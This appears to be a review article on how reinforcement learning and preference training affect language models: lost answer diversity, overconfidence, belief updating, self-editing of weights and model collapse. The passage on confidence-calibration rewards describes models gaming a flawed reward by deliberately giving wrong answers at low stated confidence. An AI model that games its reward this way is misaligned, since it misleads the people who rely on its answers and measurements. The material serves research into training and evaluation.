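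High entropy is not a goal in itself, however. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six methods and found that entropy did not predict which would be most accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL-1.5B came to vary its wording more but its final answers less. During training, the average entropy of its next-token predictions rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Low entropy also does not show whether a model is well calibrated, that is, whether its confidence is justified.

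### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues tested whether RLVR changes which questions a model can solve. They gave the same questions to a model before and after reinforcement learning, sampled many answers to each, and counted a question as solved if at least one answer passed the check. This measures practical support at a given number of attempts. In mathematics, they allowed 8,192 attempts per question for most models and 4,096 for 14-billion-parameter models. They allowed 1,024 or 2,048 attempts in most other subjects, up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and only 256 in the OLMo comparison.

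| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the questions its starting model could solve, even though its developers used several measures against entropy collapse. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. The models differ in many ways besides size, so the table doesn't show that larger size reduces the loss.

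Training mainly made the model more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, where neighbouring points must get different colours, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, the starting model and the trained model both solved every puzzle. On AIME 2024, by contrast, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25 (83.3%).

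When correct answers are very rare, luck alone can move a question in or out of the solved set. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses. The model may also still be able to solve a lost question. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

A more serious difficulty, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that often only the final answer is checked. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the correct one. Some of the starting model's extra successes may therefore be lucky guesses, and a model that stopped making them would have lost nothing of value. This objection is weaker for questions with long or unusual answers, such as programs that must pass tests.

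Supervised training did not cause the same net loss. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems in two ways, with example solutions and with DAPO. When allowed 256 attempts, the model solved at least as many questions as before on all six benchmarks after supervised training, but fewer on four of them after DAPO. On one benchmark, DAPO scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

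### Evidence that training extends what models can solve

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce, but does not extend its reasoning beyond the base model's. Several later findings fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work that recovered most of the accuracy gain by swapping a few of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers where the base model was uncertain.

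Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling total can hide real gains. The measure in dispute is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability 1/8 per attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers and harm performance on other problems. Most updates in ordinary RLVR are on problems like this. In one run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

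Chen and colleagues also found that during ordinary training the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. A group of eight wrong answers contains nothing correct to reinforce, so its updates can only make those answers less likely and leave more probability for everything else. Standard GRPO would have ignored these groups. This experiment is better evidence than the falling totals because the researchers changed what the model trained on and measured the effect.

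Results from a much larger model also suggest that both sides are partly right. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model without a supervised stage first. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. Training apparently enabled the model to solve new problems at first, then mostly made it more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even with a lenient check that discounts improvements in formatting.

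The dispute is partly about how many attempts to count. In another set of graph-colouring puzzles that Wu and colleagues studied, the starting model solved 2% of the puzzles within eight attempts and 90% within 4,096, while ProRL solved all of them within eight. The starting model already gave the solutions positive probability, but when only eight attempts are allowed, the trained model can solve puzzles that the starting model usually can't.

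The narrowing also depends on the algorithm. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many randomly altered copies of a model's weights, score each copy's answers and move the weights towards the better copies. After training on school mathematics, GRPO scored below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved the average at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though their gains at one attempt were smaller than GRPO's. Both methods learn from the same kind of reward, so learning from rewards doesn't inevitably make a model lose rarer solutions.

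### Whether lost answers return

Continuing the same training usually doesn't bring lost answers back. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of lost questions grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Individual questions can return. On AIME 2024, the one question missing at steps 30 and 60 returned at step 90 and was lost again at step 120, though a change of one question could easily be chance.

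*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks which problems a model learns to solve and later gets wrong over 450 training steps. Under GRPO, the model solved about 500 problems at some point, but near the end it was getting about 190 of them wrong. Having the model review problems it had already mastered reduced that number to about 155 without slowing the learning of new ones.

Retraining a model on a problem it can no longer solve reliably can restore that ability but worsen its performance on other problems. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on one problem at a time and then returned to the first. The model's success on that problem rose again, but its average on the full test fell from 80.16 to 78.47.

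Replay, which brings earlier responses back into training, has preserved variety better. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts how many different ways a model can solve a problem. For a 3-billion-parameter model, RLVR reduced this variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model could solve in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128. Replay reversed the collapse without reducing accuracy and raised the share of groups that gave a training signal.

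These answers are therefore lost in practice but not permanently. They keep a positive probability, which training on labelled examples can quickly raise. The model may not recover them through its own attempts, though, because it gets no reward for an answer it never samples.

In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter model nearly stopped learning for this reason. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, most groups had equal rewards and gave the model nothing to learn from. Its accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run. Restarting from the checkpoint at step 3,600 would be better than waiting for a recovery.

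## Language models after post-training: confidence and response to evidence

Post-training makes some answers very rare and others very probable, and some of the probable ones are wrong. A model that is 99% sure of a false claim is badly calibrated, but it may still be able to update. If it gives the claim odds of 99 to 1 and updates by Bayes' rule, seven pieces of evidence that each halve the odds will bring them below even. A model that gives the claim odds of only 3 to 2 can't update if it treats everything in its prompt as equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

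Researchers have mostly studied the two faults separately. Some ask whether post-training, the training that follows pretraining, makes a model overconfident in its answers. Others ask how a model's beliefs change when it reasons further or reads new evidence.

### Wrong answers at 95% confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, fresh from pretraining, with the versions that their developers had tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. The researchers measured confidence by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 scores about 0.96. They counted answers that scored at least 0.95 and were wrong:

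| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Ratio | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 96% | 77% |

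The ratios exaggerate the change, because tuning also raised the number of confident right answers by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. The last two columns, calculated from the same counts, are a fairer measure. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. A three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has an overall probability of 0.86, so a model that is right 89% of the time may be only slightly overconfident. The models that are right 74% to 77% of the time are clearly overconfident.

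The exact figures also need some caution. Huang and colleagues report 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 924 in another, and their tables are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy. But every table shows a large rise in confident errors.

### Chat formatting and the stages of training

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. To find out whether this format causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions as plain text:

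| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, with chat format | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1 times as many confident errors as their base models, so the change in the weights explains part of the increase. But Huang and colleagues overstate its effect when they attribute most of the increase to the weights, because removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama.

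Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide better evidence that training is the main cause in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. The error averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. The format may matter less here because the model only has to pick a letter.

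Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, has public checkpoints from every stage of its training. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors increased at each stage, from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after RLVR. The share of confident answers that were right fell from 96% to 92%, 88% and 87%.

### Why preference training keeps widening the margin

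Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, learns from pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The margin, Δ, is the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size β × σ(−βΔ), where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. If β is 0.1, this is 0.05 at the start, when Δ is 0, and about 0.0007 when Δ is 50. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers the loss further. Even if a pair concerns a fact the model never learned, training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident in one response.

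Huang and colleagues' argument shows only that margins would grow without limit if training never stopped. In practice, the push soon becomes tiny and developers stop training. Supervised training would also increase margins without limit when the data list a single answer to each question, because its push on the correct answer's score, 1 − p, never reaches zero. The argument covers only the pairs in the training data, so the evidence that confidence spreads to unrelated questions comes only from the experiments.

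Post-training doesn't seem to erase a model's internal information about which answers are doubtful. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the network's internal activity. Given one of each, it identified the right one about 80% of the time, both for the base Mistral-7B and after ten passes of DPO.

Their remedy puts a ceiling on βΔ:

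ceiling = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model is certain and 2.3 if its entropy is half the maximum. The method deliberately sets a pair's gradient to zero once the pair reaches its ceiling, so the pair no longer affects the weights.

Huang and colleagues tested the ceiling on an already tuned Mistral-7B. After one pass through the preference data, the model made 1,591 confident errors with the ceiling and 1,630 without it, a reduction of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35.3%. The model made 1,615 such errors before this training, so the ceiling mostly prevented new errors and removed few old ones. Calibration error still rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.363 after the tenth. The larger reduction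 comes from a stress test much longer than the single pass in their main comparison.

### Calibration under reinforcement learning

RLVR normally rewards a model only for a right answer, so reporting uncertainty earns no reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the overall calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because more of the confident answers were right. A second measure, which covers only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, this measure could never exceed the first, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the model became more accurate but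 also more overconfident where it was already overconfident.

Entropy loss during RLVR appears to be part of the cause. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different entropy bonuses. Ordinary GRPO raised the probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. A negative bonus, which speeds up entropy loss, made this effect worse, and a positive bonus made it milder. Because the researchers changed the bonus themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it covers only one model.

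Rewards can also teach a model to state its confidence accurately, but a badly designed reward can encourage it to give wrong answers on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on the stated confidence c. If a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², a model with a 60% chance of being right does best to state 0.6, for an expected reward of −0.24. But it could earn almost 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence close to zero. Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer removes this incentive. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p², or 0.36 at 60%, so it always gains by improving its chances. The paper reports that models do exploit the flawed kind of reward on real datasets.

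Ma and colleagues use separate rewards to train accuracy and calibration. Their model writes its answer and then a number for its confidence. They reward the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for being close to a blend of whether this answer was right and how often the model's other attempts at the problem were right. Calibration error fell to 0.128, while accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO. A method that combined both goals in a single reward reached a similar calibration error, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy. The calibration errors measure the confidence the model states, so the probabilities of its answer tokens may still be too high.

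Supervised training after reinforcement learning can also improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on labelled answers and on judgements of whether its own answers were right. For reasoning tasks, they used the model's own correct solutions so that its style of reasoning would change little. Across seven tasks, average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. The training data covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on others.

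According to the abstract of the same paper, GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but the paper's results are mixed. Further training lowered calibration error to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. GRPO barely changed how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and DPO slightly worsened it.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) looked at developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

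### The martingale property

Calibration tests compare confidence with accuracy at one moment, so they can't show how a model's beliefs change. One test of change uses the martingale property, which is that a Bayesian agent's expected posterior equals its prior. The agent may think its belief is more likely to rise than fall, but it expects an average change of zero, because if it expected a rise on average, it should have raised its belief already. Suppose an agent considers a coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It expects heads with probability 0.75, which would raise its belief that the coin is two-headed to 2/3, and tails with probability 0.25, which would lower that belief to zero. The average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which is its present belief.

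He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models have this property when they reason step by step. They fitted a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a claim the model rates 90% likely will gain, on average, 8 percentage points more in the next step than a claim it rates 10% likely.

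The tests covered three kinds of question: forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models answered each kind under three system prompts, for a total of 54 settings. M was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. The three negative scores all came from paper acceptance questions in which the prompt told the model to stick to its initial belief. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely helped. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

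Settings with more entrenchment tended to produce less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Settings with M near zero did slightly better than that, and those with M around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across settings, and the researchers could not show the same link for paper reviews.

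### What the Martingale Score can miss

A positive score could reflect a change in tone rather than belief, and these tests don't fully rule that out. A chain of reasoning often begins with hedged language and ends with a firm conclusion. He et al. had another model, GPT-4o, rate the belief expressed in the text, so its ratings could have shifted with the tone. They correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), but tone may affect people's ratings in the same way. The score's link with forecasting error suggests that tone doesn't fully explain it.

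The score also can't detect a complete inability to update. An agent whose belief never changes has an M of zero, the same as a perfect Bayesian's. The positive scores show that the models' beliefs did change, in a biased way. These changes were responses to the models' own reasoning, since He and colleagues left tests with newly found outside evidence for future work.

He and colleagues tested models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, that are well behind current ones, and they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Their results allow a rough comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model as V3. With no system prompt, R1 scored lower than V3 on forecasts (0.021 against 0.034), opinions (0.050 against 0.116) and papers (0.068 against 0.103). R1 and V3 differ in other ways, but this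 comparison doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning makes entrenchment worse.

### How models respond to new evidence

As He and colleagues recount, Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that models given enough coin flips in a prompt update roughly as a Bayesian would, even when they start with a biased prior. In the same year, however, Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that the models they tested failed to update properly about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. Training the models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian made them update better, so at least part of the failure was reversible.

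In tests, models usually change their beliefs in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models assessed hypotheses such as "this drug makes this gene more active". On average, every model became more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, but some changed their confidence much more than others given the same evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant's guilt from several pieces of evidence. Their beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer for large models and less for small ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a prompt, but concludes that they could already make complex updates with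 suitable tools.

Updating can get worse during a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs decoded from models' internal activity during repeated games with those a Bayesian would hold. In Llama 3.1 70B, early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. Playing a game doesn't change the weights, so the model should update normally again in a new conversation.

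Models have particular trouble dropping a conclusion when its support disappears. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tests this by having a model solve a logic problem, then changing one premise and having it answer again. Qwen3-1.7B got 20 of 30 problems right at first but only 14 after the change. Its errors after the change came only when support for a conclusion was removed or reversed, not when support was added. The model and the test are both small, but *DERELAB* (2026) reports a similar bias more widely. It found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed.

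Models' confidence also depends on things that aren't evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Each model rated all four options for every question, so the attribution carried no information about whether an answer was right. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence without retraining.

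A model should change its answer in response to evidence but not mere pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests these separately by following a model's first answer with either an objection such as "are you sure?" or a note containing relevant facts. As the title indicates, training a model to resist such objections can also make it respond less to relevant facts. A stubborn model would therefore appear to have good judgement on a test that uses only pressure.

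### Whether overconfidence stops a model updating

Language models can easily be led to withdraw answers they gave with high confidence. Huang and colleagues asked tuned models to review answers they had given with at least 95% confidence and to say "I do not know" if they were uncertain. The preference-trained version of Tülu 3 kept only 1.9% of its correct answers and withdrew 407 of them, although the request contained no evidence against them. Its token probabilities reflected how likely it was to give an answer the first time, but were of little use in predicting what it would do when asked again.

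When Huang and colleagues drew new answers to the same questions with some randomness, tuned models repeated about 70% of their confident errors. This doesn't show that the models can't respond to evidence, because a new sample gives them no new evidence. A Bayesian with the same beliefs would repeat its errors too.

Overconfident models can also use evidence that corrects them. Xie and colleagues started from a Qwen3-4B model that was badly overconfident on trivia questions, yet its accuracy rose from 54% to 73% when its prompt included retrieved documents. Some of that gain must come from questions on which the model was already unsure, so the result doesn't show that it gave each document the right weight.

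The same experiment suggests a more serious problem, that an overconfident model can miss evidence it would have learned from, much like the agent that never tries the unfamiliar option. Xie and colleagues built a system that retrieves documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. The original model's confidence was almost always very high or very low, so even with a threshold of 0.9 the system retrieved documents for only 31% of the questions. Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 17.8 if the system had retrieved documents for every question. After the supervised training that restored calibration, a threshold of 0.7 led the system to retrieve documents for 58% of the questions and gain 18.8 of a possible 19.8 points.

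The measured overconfidence therefore isn't an inability to update, though it may make correction slower and rarer. Studies of belief revision find failures that vary with the task, the wording and the length of the interaction. A better prompt, a tool or further training can reduce some of these failures. Whether post-training causes them is less clear. A direct test would start a base model and its tuned version at the same level of confidence, give both the same counter-evidence, and compare how much their confidence changes.

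## Language models that train on their own edits

Developers normally decide what a language model trains on and with which settings. A model can also make some of these decisions itself by writing its own training examples or changing its weights directly. If it keeps these edits, each one changes the weights that produce the next, so one bad edit can spoil the ones that follow.

### How SEAL works

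SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), trains a model to write useful edits to itself. In the main test, the model has to absorb a short passage so that it can later answer questions about it from memory:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications. This list is the self-edit.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list by gradient descent, which changes only a small add-on to the weights, known as an adapter.
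3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit.
4. The model trains on the self-edits that earned the highest rewards, so that it writes better ones next time.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50 passages per round and five self-edits per passage. On new passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training with SEAL's self-edits. Its accuracy was 39.7% with self-edits it wrote before any training in step 4, and 46.3% with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

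In a second test, a model with a billion parameters used a few examples to prepare itself for visual puzzles. It chose how to vary the examples, what step size to use and how many times to go through the data. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the higher figure is based on only 40 attempts at eight puzzles. The researchers had picked those puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings.

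The model controls only part of its own learning, since people fixed the reward, the questions and the use of gradient descent. As Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Editing*, SEAL also discards the changed weights after each episode, so edits don't normally build up. To test what happens when they do, Zweiger and colleagues kept the changes from eight passages in a row and retested the model on the earlier passages after each one. Its accuracy on them declined gradually but did not collapse. The reward had depended only on the current passage, so training did not encourage the model to protect what it already knew.

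### A hundred edits in a row

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a longer run of 100 passages in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. In their method, SCoL, the model selects up to ten of its 28 layers, and training on the passage changes only those. The reward is accuracy on the new passage minus a penalty for accuracy lost on earlier ones.

| Method | Accuracy right after each edit | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
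|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

After 100 edits, even SCoL did worse on the earlier passages than a model that had never trained on them. The SEAL model scored 1.3%, so its edits had destroyed much more than what it learned from the passages. It also averaged only 13.7% on passages it had just trained on, less than half the score of the unedited model. The model may have stopped learning from later edits, which would be a loss of plasticity, or it may have become worse at answering any question. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Training only the last ten layers every time preserved almost as much as SCoL did, so most of the benefit for earlier passages seems to come from leaving the other layers unchanged.

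*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that rejects or scales down edits that would cause too much forgetting. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own templates for self-edits, although a fixed procedure still applies the edits.

Long runs can also ruin the skill the training is meant to improve. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from its own attempts at competitive programming problems. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several other cases in which gains from self-generated training stalled or reversed over many rounds.

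### Models that write their own weights

Zhang and Li removed gradient descent. Their system, SelfWrite, gives a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and to its right and wrong answers on mathematics problems. The model can compare its internal activity on the two sets of answers and write a program that weakens a pattern typical of its failures. In each generation, eight separate sessions propose one edit each. An outside program tests every edit on 500 problems that the model never sees, using four answers per problem, and keeps the best edit if it beats the current model. The edited model then writes the next edits.

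Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four edits gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth generation gained nothing. The test accepts any gain, without the margin for error that the Two-Gate rule requires, so the third edit passed with two more right answers out of 2,000. On another 500 problems not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000, so chance may explain some of the gain.

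*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain of 6.6 points on 490 new problems from a similar method. But every session started from the original weights, so this result doesn't show what happens when edits build up. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit after testing it. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with nine billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

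The 27-billion-parameter model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten some weights with noise, raising the copy's accuracy on mathematics problems from zero to 33%. But the undamaged model wrote the repair, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can recover when its own reasoning is damaged.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that agents acting in an environment went through many rounds of weight edits without collapse, and stresses that people can read, test and undo each edit.

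### How training on one's own output narrows a model

SEAL's passages and questions give the model information from outside. A model that trains only on its own output gets no new information and can lose some of what it had.

Suppose a learner fits a bell curve to 100 measurements by copying their mean and variance. It then draws 100 new values from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The average of 100 samples lies a little closer to them than the true mean does, so their variance around that average is, in expectation, 1% lower than the variance of the curve they came from. After t rounds,

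expected variance = starting variance × 0.99ᵗ

After 500 rounds, less than 1% of the starting variance remains. The learner now predicts almost the same value every time, and random drift, rather than evidence, determined that value.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant, while a typical run has only about 0.6% of its variance left after 500 rounds. Increasing the number of samples per round slows the loss roughly in proportion. With 10,000 samples per round, about 95% of the expected variance would remain after 500 rounds even without the correction.

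Words can disappear completely. Suppose each new model copies the word frequencies in a text that the previous model generated. If a word is missing from one of these texts, its frequency becomes zero and it never returns, much like a hypothesis with a zero prior. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). For 100 rounds, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that occurred 10 times, but more than 99.99% for one that occurred 1,000 times. Rare words therefore tend to disappear first. Someone outside the loop can restore a lost word by adding a text that contains it.

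Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. To test for it, they trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token block of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations.

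Later models predicted real text less well. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced, so their output narrowed and errors accumulated. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, performance declined only slightly. They also trained that version for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. The models generated text by searching for high-probability continuations, which probably narrowed the output faster than ordinary sampling would have.

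### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each new dataset replaces the one before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Later models got worse when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but they did as well as the first or better when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

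In the bell curve example, a learner that keeps all its data and adds 100 new values each round loses little variance, because the new values make up a shrinking share of the total. The expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, and never drops below 98% of its starting value.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, building on work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. If one round of fitting causes one unit of error, 100 rounds cause 100 units when each dataset replaces the last, but no more than about 1.6 when each is added to the earlier ones. Even if the dataset grows at the same rate, the error still grows without limit when all the data come from the latest model, reaching about 5 units after 100 rounds.

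Accumulation did not fully protect every type of model. In a model that generated pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Later work qualifies the finding that accumulating data prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that each round has enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast despite accumulation. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that adding a small fixed share of human data isn't enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough share of real data.

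Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a series of models as collapsing only if its error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a series as collapsing if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A series whose error levels off at a high value would collapse only under the second definition.

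### Agents that rewrite their code around a fixed model

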